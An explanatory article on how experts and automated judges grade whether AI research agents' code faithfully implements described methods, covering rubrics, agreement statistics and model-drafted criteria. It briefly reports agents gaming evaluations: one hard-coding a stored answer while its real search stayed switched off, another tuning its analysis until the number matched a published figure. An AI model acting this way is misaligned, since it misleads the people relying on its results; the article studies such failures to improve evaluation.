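# The cost of expert grading in checking whether AI research agents implement methods faithfully

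## What faithfulness grading checks and why it needs experts

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes and runs experiments with little or no human help. Faithfulness grading checks whether the agent's code carries out the method described in the accompanying text. Mismatches can be small and hard to spot. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a dataset of mismatches between scientific papers and their code, includes one from a neural network whose layers depend on a vector of settings. In the paper, two small networks turn that vector into a scale σ and a shift μ, and the layer replaces its features f with σ·f + μ, an affine transform. The code first passes both σ and μ through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. As a result, the coded layer can only shrink features and shift them upwards, whereas the layer described in the paper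 can also amplify them, reverse their sign or shift them downwards. The code still runs without crashing, and a reader who does not know the technique could easily mistake the sigmoid for a routine implementation detail.

### Discrepancies and faithful implementations

An implementation is faithful if it carries out the method as described in every respect that matters to the scientific claim. A discrepancy is a meaningful mismatch between the description and the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych count a mismatch as meaningful when it changes the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They exclude standard engineering that authors rarely write down, such as a tiny constant added to a denominator to avoid division by zero. They also exclude default settings that differ from the paper's if the user can restore the paper's values through a configuration file.

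Their discrepancies come in three kinds. In a *difference*, the code does something other than what the text describes, such as the sigmoid or the use of L2 normalisation where the text says L1. Differences make up 55% of the 92 real cases in the dataset. In a *code omission*, the text describes a step that appears nowhere in the repository. In a *paper omission*, the code contains a critical component that the text never mentions. Paper omissions require the most knowledge from a grader. For the other two kinds, the grader can use the text as a checklist, but here the grader has to search the code for undescribed components and decide whether each is ordinary engineering or part of the reason the method works.

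Graders of agents use similar categories. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) has agents re-implement social-science analyses from a summary of the methods. Its verdicts on each divergence include "contradicts", "omission" and "consistent". "Consistent" also covers points that neither the summary nor the agent's code addresses, which is fair to the agent but leaves open whether the analysis matches the original.

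Excluding bugs, one of the exclusions Baumgärtner and Gurevych make, is a poor fit for agents. They exclude bugs because they consider them unrelated to the paper's description. But if a bug changes what the method computes, the code does not implement the method. Someone deciding whether to believe an agent's result has little reason to care whether the agent made a mistake or substituted a different method.

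Agents often produce discrepancies, but the measured rate depends a good deal on who is counting and what they include. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 agent runs on tasks drawn from published science and found an implementation discrepancy in 72.1% of them, typically a procedure that the methods section describes but the code never implements. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each and found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of the 135. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) uses a category closer to plain omission, such as a baseline named in the plan but missing from the code, or an ablation never run. It reports lower rates, from 17.9% of papers for Claude Code to 33.3% for Kimi Code.

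Both Fei and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used language models to do the counting. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model that was also one of the nine agents being judged and the only one with no recorded paper–code mismatches. It may be the most careful agent, but it may also have graded its own work too leniently, and expert grades on the same papers are needed to check.

An agent's code can run without implementing the method as described. Results that look right are also weak evidence of faithfulness, because quite different procedures can produce similar numbers, and an agent that knows the target result can adjust its analysis until it matches.

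A grader therefore needs more than the final report. An agent's submission for a task consists of code, logs and results, and Lee and colleagues also require a written paper. Graders of published systems often have less material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 runnable systems, a few of them older than language models, and found that 83% came with released code but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

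### How a rubric turns the question into a score

The median repository in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's data is about 39,000 tokens (word fragments) long, so no one can judge its faithfulness in one pass. Graders break the judgment into parts with a rubric, a list or tree of criteria specific to one paper or method. The best-known rubrics come from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which agents replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each tree starts with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The rubric's writers split each requirement into narrower ones until an expert who knows the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. A grader marks these smallest items, called leaf criteria, pass or fail. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 leaf criteria, and each rubric took several weeks to write with help from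 one of the paper's authors.

PaperBench has three types of leaf:

- A *code development* leaf asks whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of some requirement, such as code that generates a named model's predictions on a named test set and scores them by exact match. The grader reads the source and the documentation.
- An *execution* leaf asks whether a particular step happened when the submission's main script ran on a fresh machine, for example whether the evaluation covered every combination of model and dataset. The grader reads the source and the log of that run.
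- A *result match* leaf asks whether the output supports a finding of the paper, for example that removing one term lowers the score in every setup. The grader looks at the log and the output files, without the source code.

Each type of leaf catches faults that another misses. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to search for the best configuration of a quantum error-correcting code. Its program contained a real search, but by default it wrote out a stored answer instead. The search ran only if someone set a switch that the evaluation never set. A code development leaf for the search could well pass, while an execution leaf would fail.

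*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case. An agent was testing the claim that a trained model reaches an accuracy of about 0.89 on samples within a certain temperature range, and it reported 0.8894. It had used the wrong input column for temperature, tried several ranges and kept the combination closest to the published figure. A result match leaf would pass this run, and the study's own grading gave it 4 out of 5 overall, "mostly reproduced". When an agent does new research, there is no published figure to match, so grading depends more on reading the code.

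Each item in the tree has a weight for its importance relative to its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Suppose someone writes a small rubric for the network with the sigmoid. The root has two branches, the layer with weight 3 and the experiment with weight 2. An agent then submits code containing the same sigmoid.

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight in branch | Verdict |
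|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer (3) | Two networks map the settings to a scale and a shift | Code development | 1 | Pass |
| Layer (3) | The layer computes σ·f + μ with σ and μ unrestricted | Code development | 2 | Fail |
| Experiment (2) | The script trains the new model and the baseline | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment (2) | The script records test errors for both | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment (2) | The new model has the lower error | Result match | 2 | Pass |

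The layer branch scores (1×1 + 2×0) / 3 = 1/3. The experiment branch scores (1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1. The root scores (3×1/3 + 2×1) / 5 = 0.6, so the submission gets 60% although the agent never built the layer that the paper is about. The weights reflect the rubric writer's judgement about what matters in the method, and the submission would have got 70% if the two layer leaves had equal weight.

Starace and colleagues wanted to measure partial progress, and a weighted average is a sensible way to do that. It does not measure faithfulness, where a single failed leaf can be decisive. Lee and colleagues instead require a submission to pass every item, and the two measures give very different results. GPT-6-Astra passed 97.8% of the items on research integrity, but only 11 of its 15 submissions passed all of them. The strict rule is closer to the definition of a faithful implementation, as long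 as every leaf in the rubric bears on the claim, but grading errors also affect it much more than they affect an average. If a grader is right about each leaf 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a flawless submission with 40 leaves has only a 67% chance (0.99^40) of passing.

### Expert labels and measures of agreement

An expert label is a human expert's verdict on a criterion or a submission, used as the standard for testing other graders. The expertise has to be quite specific. Huang and colleagues had each test run scored by the scientist who wrote the study being reproduced, because the quality of a reproduction often depends on details that the original authors can best assess. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked discrepancies that models had reported beyond the known ones, they used only papers on language and vision, their own fields.

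An automated judge is a language model, alone or with tools, that grades submissions in place of a human. Testing one means comparing its verdicts with expert labels. Suppose an expert passes 80 of 100 leaves and fails the other 20. The judge fails 15 leaves, including 12 that the expert failed.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of leaves with the same verdict from both | 89 of 100, or 89% |
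| Precision | Share of the judge's fails that the expert also failed | 12 of 15, or 80% |
| Recall | Share of the expert's fails that the judge also failed | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity | Share of truly met criteria that the judge passes | 77 of 80, or 96% |
| Specificity | Share of truly unmet criteria that the judge fails | 12 of 20, or 60% |
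| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | 0.62 |

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which verdict counts as the target. The table treats unmet criteria as the target. If met criteria are the target instead, the same verdicts give the judge an F1 of 0.93. Targeting unmet criteria is more informative for faithfulness, because a human reviewer can look into a false alarm, whereas a missed discrepancy goes unnoticed.

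Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. In the example, chance agreement is 71%, so the judge's 89% is less impressive than it looks. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), experts passed only 94 of 435 model-written proofs, so a rule that fails every proof agrees with them 78.4% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

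When grades fall on a scale of several points, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Huang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.69 between their judge and their experts. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement among any number of graders. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark on replicating social and behavioural science, three human evaluators reached an alpha of 0.591. Human graders also disagree on this work, which limits how closely any judge can be expected to match them.

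Rank agreement compares only the order of submissions, not their scores. If an expert puts submission A above B and B above C, a judge that does the same has perfect rank agreement, even if it gives each of them 20 points too many. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) relies on this kind of comparison and reports that human rankings of replication attempts correlated better with a judge that had a rubric for each task than with one that used the same general prompt for all tasks. Rank agreement is enough for choosing the better of two attempts, but it does not establish that the better one is faithful.

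All of this takes expert time. Someone who understands the method has to write and weight the criteria, and someone then has to apply each criterion to every submission. An automated judge can take over the second job, but experts must still label enough work to find out how often the judge is wrong.

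## Writing a rubric by hand: the steps and the hours

Writing the rubrics took longer than any other part of building PaperBench, according to Starace and colleagues, who describe the process from choosing the papers to the final sign-off.

### From paper to finished rubric

The team started with the Spotlight and Oral papers of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, first removed papers that lacked a substantial experiment, needed several machines, relied on closed models or required new data from human participants. It also removed papers too vague to replicate from the text, and papers where at least three-quarters of the authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely. The team then picked papers at random from the rest, read each one for problems the filters had missed, and contacted 42 authors to find 20 who agreed to help.

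The reported hours therefore come from fairly favourable cases, with a clear paper, modest hardware and an author willing to answer questions. A research agent's new method may be described less clearly and have no human author to ask.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, which then went through several rounds of internal review. After that, the paper's original author checked the draft and gave expert advice under a formal agreement. This stage often took several more rounds, because the team had questions about the paper's methods or results that only the author could answer. The answers went into an addendum to the paper, which also lists the parts an agent may leave out. Agents receive the addendum but not the rubric. Where necessary, the team wrote a second addendum for the judge alone, with reference information for grading.

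The team also set every item's weight by hand, without considering how hard the item is to implement. Each paper needed between 94 and 2,551 weights, because branches have weights as well as leaves.

The finished rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaves, with a median of 192. The largest is for a study of training neural networks to solve differential equations. It has 1,815 execution leaves, presumably because the study has many runs to check, and only 126 code development leaves. Across all 20 papers, code development leaves make up 44% of the 8,316 total, and the median rubric has about 90 of them. Someone who only wanted to compare code with a described method could therefore write a much shorter rubric than PaperBench's totals suggest.

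### Three descriptions of the effort

Starace and colleagues report that each paper took "multiple weeks" from first reading to final sign-off, which would include any waiting between rounds of review. They say an expert needs "several full days" to create one rubric, and that a rubric and its addendum together took "many tens of hours" of labour on average. These figures are compatible if the last one includes the work of people besides the main writer. Three to five working days come to 24 to 40 hours, and a second engineer, the reviewers and the paper's author could easily double that.

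The labour estimate is the one to use for a budget, although it is imprecise. If "many tens" means 30 to 90 hours per rubric, the 20 rubrics took 600 to 1,800 hours. At $100 an hour, the rate Starace and colleagues assume for an expert grader, one rubric would cost $3,000 to $9,000.

A shortage of skilled writers may limit the supply of rubrics more than money does. The team found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality it wanted, so a laboratory that needs ten times as many rubrics can't get them just by hiring ten times as many writers.

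### What makes the work slow

The rubric writer first has to understand the method well enough to know which details matter. The sigmoid in the earlier example changes the method, while a tiny constant in a denominator does not. The code doesn't show which one matters, and a paper may describe both equally briefly.

The writer also has to settle what the paper leaves open. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid, because someone had to choose what counts as important for replication. One person's choices can be idiosyncratic. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents write user documentation for software, one maintainer per repository wrote the criteria. The maintainers' preferences were defensible, but they changed what the benchmark measured. Their lists were also incomplete. When experts later saw criteria from another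 source, they often agreed with ones they had not thought of. In PaperBench, a second engineer, internal reviewers and the paper's original author add hours, but they make such gaps less likely.

The writer next splits the requirements until each leaf takes no more than 15 minutes to check, which is PaperBench's limit. The items under a heading should together cover it, so that a submission that meets all of them also meets the heading. Nobody will check any part of the method that the writer forgets. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, attributes the substantial agreement between its three automated judges to criteria that each cover one thing and make sense on their own. That explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

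Finally, the writer has to avoid criteria that fail correct work. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared six hand-written checks with twelve model-generated ones on a set of correct and flawed reports. Both lists caught every flaw, so both would have looked perfect if tested only on flawed reports. But the hand-written checks passed 95.8% of the correct reports, and the generated ones only 4.2%. Changing the judge, or presenting the checks as a paragraph instead of a list, made little difference.

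This problem is especially difficult for code, because programmers can write the same computation in many ways. The rubric writer has to imagine implementations that differ from the author's and decide in advance which still count as the same method.

### One detail turned into a leaf

Starace and colleagues published an excerpt from the rubric for a reinforcement learning paper. The paper's method includes an encoder, a network whose inputs include rewards (numerical scores for an agent's behaviour). The encoder receives each reward as one of 32 bins instead of an exact number.

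The leaf for this detail is five levels below the root. The root covers the whole replication, and the four levels between them narrow from the necessary methods to the model's architecture, the encoder–decoder network and the encoder. The leaf requires code that rescales the reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down. A rescaled reward of 0.05 becomes 1.6 and goes into bin 1. Code that rounded to the nearest whole number would put it in bin 2.

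The table compares this wording with three alternatives invented for illustration.

| Wording | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The encoder handles rewards as the paper describes | The grader has to return to the paper and work out what this involves |
| The encoder sorts rewards into 32 bins | Bins of unequal width would pass, although they give the encoder different inputs |
| The encoder rescales the reward to [0, 1], multiplies by 32 and rounds down (PaperBench, paraphrased) | The treatment of the highest possible reward is unclear |
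| The code applies a floor function to 32 times the rescaled reward | Code that finds the same bin from a list of boundaries would fail |

PaperBench's wording causes a small problem. If the 32 bins are numbered 0 to 31, a rescaled reward of exactly 1 gives 32, which has no bin. A careful programmer would put that reward in bin 31, and a literal-minded grader could fail the code for departing from the formula. The rescaling also needs a lowest and a highest reward. If a paper doesn't state them, the rubric writer has to ask the author and put the answer in the addendum, or agents will lose marks for failing to guess them.

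All this concerns one line of code. The same rubric has 305 other code development leaves.

### Hours in other expert-written rubric sets

Two other projects give figures for expert-written rubrics, though both grade written answers instead of code. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) recruited professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Each writer spent about 10 to 20 hours on a task, thinking up a question that would need a report of several pages, writing around 15 to 60 criteria with a justification for each, and grading three model-written answers. Writers could not use language models at any stage.

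The figure covers the writers' time, so the reviewers' time is probably extra. Reviewers approved each stage before the writer moved on, and they marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. The writers had already passed a test of their expertise and had about five years of professional experience on average. Knowing the subject evidently isn't enough to write good criteria at the first attempt, which is consistent with the trouble PaperBench's team had training others.

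*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human labour for 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question. The questions are for systems that search the web and write long reports, and range from technical topics to consumer advice. One expert drafted each question and its criteria, a second revised them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third independently reviewed the final version. "Expert" has a weaker meaning here than in PaperBench, because the writers had a strong background in science or engineering and chose fields they knew, but weren't specialists in each topic.

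| Rubric set | Work to grade | Criteria per task | Reported effort | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Code, logs and results replicating a machine learning paper | 69 to 1,963, mean 416 | Many tens of hours per paper | Rubric and addendum |
| ProfBench | Professional report of several pages | About 15 to 60, mean 31 | 10 to 20 hours per task | One writer's question, criteria and grading of three answers |
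| ResearchRubrics | Long answer to an open-ended question | 20 to 43, mean 26 | About 28 hours per question | All human labour on the benchmark |

Dividing hours by criteria gives roughly 4 to 13 minutes per leaf for PaperBench, 20 to 40 minutes for ProfBench and just over an hour for ResearchRubrics. Many of PaperBench's leaves probably repeat one requirement across different datasets or settings, which takes little extra thought, and the other two totals include work besides writing criteria. The gap is therefore weak evidence that rubrics for code are quick to write, and hours per paper are a safer basis for planning.

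Writers for ProfBench and ResearchRubrics invented their own questions, so they could stick to subjects they knew. PaperBench's engineers had to master a method that someone else had designed, as must anyone who writes a rubric to check an agent's research.

### Whether a more reliable judge needs less detail

Starace and colleagues suggest that writing a rubric could take less work as automated judges improve, because experts would not need to split it as finely for a more reliable judge. If a judge could determine what a correct encoder involves without being told, the rubric would not need a separate leaf for each of the encoder's parts.

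They tried something close to this by merging everything below a chosen depth of the tree into single items, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. On one submission, merging below the third level produced almost the same overall score as the full rubric at a tenth of the grading cost. They describe the result as preliminary and also saw cases where the approach worked poorly.

This experiment doesn't answer the question about writing costs, because each merged item still contained the text of all the leaves beneath it. Experts had already split the rubric into those leaves, and merging them only reduced the number of verdicts the judge gave. A similar overall score also doesn't show that the judge detected the same faults.

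Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, did remove detail from rubrics, though for exam questions. Six configurations of two inexpensive language models served as judges and graded answers to twelve questions with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so the detailed criteria added nothing measurable. With neither, reliability fell to 0.628, scores rose, and the amount of reasoning a judge did began to affect its grades.

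If the same held for code, experts could skip most of the splitting and give the judge a reference implementation. But new research often has no implementation other than the code being checked. Even for published papers, Starace and colleagues found that the original code was often incomplete or contained bugs.

Lin also had no human graders, so the reliability figures measure agreement among judges, which can be misleading. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Clearer wording can lead judges to share an interpretation that the experts don't hold.

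Several results suggest that strong judges still benefit from specific criteria. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, three judges that gave a verdict without any criteria passed most of the reports that had missed a finding. Even the strictest, Claude Opus, passed 75% of them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests automated judges of research agents, found that explicit criteria helped every model it compared detect faults in final outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's leading model at the time of the test, gained the most, at 33.7 percentage points. The study concludes that rubrics help most when the judge is strong enough to apply them.

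Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared rubrics with different levels of detail on medical questions. Qwen models acting as judges chose the better of two answers more accurately with criteria written for the specific question than with 37 criteria shared between questions, five general ones or none. With coarser criteria, they often tied the two answers by passing both. But the coarse criteria in this test were generic, and an item that is coarse but specific to one paper, such as "the encoder has been implemented", might do better.

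*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the conjecture some support. It describes a system in which one model learned to write rubrics for another model, the judge, to apply. The first model had to write precise criteria when the judge was small, but could leave them vague when the judge was larger. Training with the precise rubrics produced better results, so being able to use vague criteria was hardly an advantage.

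Adding words to a criterion can make it easier or harder to apply. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that, in essay scoring and instruction following, examples and context brought automated judges closer to human graders, while more complex criteria tended to have the opposite effect. Sharma and colleagues found much the same for answers from Google's research agent. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised the F1 between judge and experts from 0.733 to 0.760, but when a language model then expanded the wording, F1 fell to 0.564. Splitting a criterion also raises the cost of grading. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were more reliable when they assessed one criterion at a time, but this requires a separate model call for each.

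Some developers use much coarser rubrics. The rubric for each task in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* has five dimensions, and only one covers whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes. The judge is a coding agent with the same tools and computing resources as the agent it grades, so it can investigate for itself. Its agreement with human rankings doesn't show how many discrepancies it misses.

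None of these studies properly tested the conjecture, which would require varying the detail of rubrics for research code and comparing weak and strong judges with expert labels. A better judge could relieve experts of much of the splitting, but someone would still have to read the paper, decide which details matter to its claim and find out what the author left out.

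## Replacing the hand-written rubric: model-drafted criteria and direct search for discrepancies

A language model can save most of the cost of writing a rubric, either by drafting the criteria for experts to correct or by reading the paper and the code together and listing the discrepancies without a rubric.

Starace and colleagues, who built PaperBench, reported in 2025 that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, could not write reliable rubrics from start to finish. Models have improved a great deal since, but the projects that now use model-drafted rubrics have also made the task easier. They give the model an expert's statement of what counts as success or let it explore the software before it writes, and in some projects people or other models then correct the draft. None of the projects described here drafted rubrics for PaperBench's papers, so it remains unclear whether a current model could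 write those rubrics alone.

### From a scientist's conditions to a rubric

Lee and colleagues drafted rubrics for research that nobody had done yet. Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, contributed 15 of their own papers. For each paper, the scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up in two or three sentences and stated the conditions a successful version would have to meet. One follow-up was to make a quantum simulation method work on hardware where each qubit connects only to its neighbours, and to measure the resulting loss of accuracy and the extra resources needed.

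Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, then expanded the scientist's answers into a task specification for the agents and two rubrics in PaperBench's file format. One rubric covers the scientific direction and the required files, and the other covers integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs. The task specification states every condition the rubrics check, whereas PaperBench hides its rubrics from agents. Because the same model wrote the specification and the rubrics, a misreading of the scientist's answers could mislead the agent and the judge in the same way.

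The scientists reviewed the drafts line by line on a web page, where they could add, delete or rewrite anything. They made 112 edits to the specifications and rubrics, or seven to eight per task. One task involves a neural network that ignores pairs of atoms beyond a certain distance, and the draft called this cutoff "smooth". The scientist changed this to "smooth, cosine-modulated". Many functions are smooth, so an agent could have followed the draft and still built a different model.

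The scientists may have made few edits because the drafts were good, or because they accepted text that looked plausible. A reviewer can also easily overlook a missing item, because reviewing mostly means reacting to what is already on the page, whereas writing a rubric requires working out what matters.

### How the drafted rubrics compared with experts' reviews

To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review papers that agents had written. Each scientist received three follow-ups to their original paper, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order and without the agents' names. For each one, the scientist said whether it achieved the goal of the follow-up, what major weaknesses a reviewer would point out, and whether it was anywhere near the original paper in quality or impact.

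The researchers split the answers into individual criticisms. Rubric coverage is the share of criticisms that at least one rubric item addresses. Matching assessments is the share of covered criticisms on which the automated judge, GPT-6-Astra, reached the same verdict as the expert. The table's percentages pool criticisms from all papers, and the counts and last column are calculated from those percentages.

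| Question | Expert criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, of those covered | Covered and agreed, of all criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the follow-up's goal | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 (94.0%) | 104 (83.2%) | 78% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 55 (75.3%) | 35 (63.6%) | 48% |

Claude drafted the rubrics before any of the papers existed, but they still covered most of the weaknesses that experts noticed. Most of the missed major weaknesses were due to the judge, which disagreed with the expert on 21 criticisms that the rubrics covered. The rubrics failed to cover another eight. For quality and impact, coverage rises to 89.1% if each paper counts equally, so the rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms on papers that drew more of them. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for how often the judge's assessment matched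 the expert's on quality and impact runs from 50% to about 80%.

One scientist complained that a paper on modelling forces between atoms summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this concern, but the judge passed the paper on both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. Better rubric coverage would not have helped, since the judge had to assess the quality of an argument and checked only whether the paper made a comparison.

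The perfect score on the first question is less informative than it looks. Under the strict rule that every item must pass, the judge found that none of the 135 submissions in the benchmark met its scientist's bar. If the experts also failed nearly all the papers they read, the two had little opportunity to disagree.

The study also starts from the experts' criticisms, so it can reveal problems that the rubrics missed, but it can't reveal rubric items that fail good work, as the generated checks in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* did.

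The main limitation for checking faithfulness is that the experts reviewed papers, and a reader cannot tell from a paper alone whether the code implements the method it describes. The expert reviews therefore provide almost no evidence on whether the judge was right about mismatches between paper and code, which were the most common integrity failure in the benchmark.

Lee and colleagues also tested how consistently two models grade by having each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra reached the same pass or fail decision on integrity all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 69.2%. But Claude was more consistent on individual integrity items, at 92.7% against 87.6%. Its inconsistent verdicts probably fell more often on the items that decided whether a submission passed. The final grades use GPT-6-Astra's majority verdict on each item, with ties counting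 as failures.

### Generated criteria beside criteria from maintainers

*DoGBench* allows a more direct comparison, because people and models wrote criteria for the same tasks without seeing each other's lists. The tasks concern software user documentation, not research code. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells documentation agents.

Its rubric generation starts with a research agent that has internet access and can install and try the software. The system turns the agent's findings into criteria and compares several attempts at the task to look for differences that the draft misses. A model from another developer then audits the result. The two models debate disputed criteria, and any criterion without specific evidence is removed. In one case, both models agreed that a feature existed but disagreed about how much it mattered, and the model that had drafted the rubric eventually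 lowered the criterion's priority.

The maintainers commented freely on anonymous attempts at the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned their comments into criteria, which the maintainers edited and approved one by one. Each maintainer rubric took roughly 30 minutes to an hour.

Across 23 tasks, the generated rubrics covered 220 of the maintainers' 242 criteria (90.9%), missed 17 and conflicted with five. The maintainers' rubrics matched only 216 of the 361 generated criteria (59.8%), counting partial matches. Of the 137 generated criteria with no counterpart, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as whether the text follows the project's formatting conventions.

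Extra criteria matter less for an average score than for a strict pass rule. Scores from the two kinds of rubric ranked pairs of attempts in the same order 85.0% of the time. But if a submission must pass every item, each unnecessary criterion gives graders another reason to reject a faithful implementation. Reviewers of generated rubrics should therefore delete unnecessary items as well as look for gaps.

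The 90.9% may be somewhat too high because a model also worded the maintainers' criteria. The two lists may therefore resemble each other more than a generated list would resemble one an expert wrote from scratch.

### How much the rubric changes when a model drafts it again

A single comparison with experts doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular draft. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) measured this for software patches in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a coding agent has to resolve a reported issue in a Python project. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored each repository as it stood before the fix and wrote a rubric, usually of about ten weighted pass-or-fail criteria. GPT-5.4 then graded patches against the rubric. The median rubric cost $0.25 to generate,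 and grading a patch cost about half a cent.

For 100 of the tasks, the team took four patches each and measured how much their rankings changed when either the grading or the rubric writing was repeated. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.960 when the judge regraded the patches with the same rubric, and fell to between 0.732 and 0.750 when the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task. Rewriting the rubric caused about four times as much variation in scores as repeating the grading, and the score of a given patch moved by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

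Each draft seems to pick somewhat different requirements from the task, and a test of how consistently a judge grades with a fixed rubric would miss most of this variation. One possible remedy is to generate several drafts, which costs little, and give an expert the merged list, although the expert would then have more duplicates and unnecessary items to remove.

Even so, under the drafted rubrics, a patch that passed the project's tests outscored one that failed them in 82.6% of within-task comparisons on average, counting ties as half. The scores are much less suited to a strict pass rule. When Gerek and colleagues graded the fixes that the projects had adopted, only 59 of the 500 satisfied every criterion in their rubric, so requiring a pass on every item would have rejected 88% of them. The cause could be unnecessary criteria, mistakes by the judge or shortcomings in the fixes, and the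 data can't separate them.

The study contains no human-written criteria, and its authors work for Faros AI, a software company. An issue report is also a simpler specification than a research paper. A patch for one issue changes a few lines, whereas a machine learning method may involve a model, a loss function, a training schedule and an evaluation that must all match the description. Drafts for research code would probably vary at least as much.

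### Listing discrepancies without a rubric

In a direct search, a model receives the paper and the code and reports every mismatch it can find. To measure how well this works, researchers need papers with known discrepancies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected such discrepancies from two sources of existing reports.

One source was GitHub, where users can report problems with a repository as "issues". The researchers gathered 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to report a mismatch, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. The other source was a set of 171 published attempts to reproduce a paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible discrepancies from these, and manual checking left 65. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked each remaining case against the paper and code, and the researchers settled disagreements. This left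 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers.

The researchers kept only cases they could verify from explicit evidence. This makes the reference set precise, but it also limits the 92 cases to discrepancies that somebody noticed, reported and described clearly. The set leaves out subtler discrepancies that nobody has noticed, and a model might do worse on those.

The real cases come almost entirely from computer science, so the team added 543 synthetic ones, many of them from physics, statistics, engineering and other fields. To create them, GPT-5 read a paper and its code and proposed small changes that would make the two disagree, typically adding two or three lines and removing about three. Detection rates were higher on the synthetic cases, but the highest, 70.0%, was for GPT-5, which had created them. Models ranked nearly the same on both sets, so the synthetic cases are useful for comparing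 models but less useful for estimating how many real discrepancies a model will miss.

Of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real cases, each detecting 43 of the 92 (46.7%). Another language model decided whether a reported discrepancy matched a known one. Its F1 against the researchers' labels was 87.5%, so the detection rates contain some measurement error.

### What the models reported and what they missed

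Models also reported many discrepancies that were not in the reference set. Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked 224 of these from 20 papers in their own fields.

| Model | Extra reports checked | Valid | Precision | Recall on the pooled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 48 | 94.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 60 | 85.7% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 103 | 69 | 67.0% | 55.8% |

The pooled set in the last column contains 129 discrepancies, combining the known ones in the 20 papers with the valid new ones and leaving out minor mismatches. It includes only discrepancies that a person or one of the three models found, so all three recall figures would be lower if it also counted any that everyone missed.

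Most reports from the two stronger models were therefore correct, but both models missed many discrepancies. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, often misinterpreted the code, for example when a variable had one name in the paper and another in the program. Each model also found valid discrepancies that the others missed. Combining several models' reports would catch more discrepancies but would also produce more false alarms for someone to sort out.

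Paper omissions, for which the text offers no checklist, were the hardest to detect, and code omissions were the easiest. Detection also became less reliable as the paper and code got longer. Most models did worst on the most recent papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training. When the researchers supplied only the code, the strongest models still kept about half of their detection rate on the real cases. This also suggests that memory of the papers helps, although the models could have used summaries in the repository instead. A research agent's new method is in no model's training data, so the published detection rates may be too high for the submissions that most need checking.

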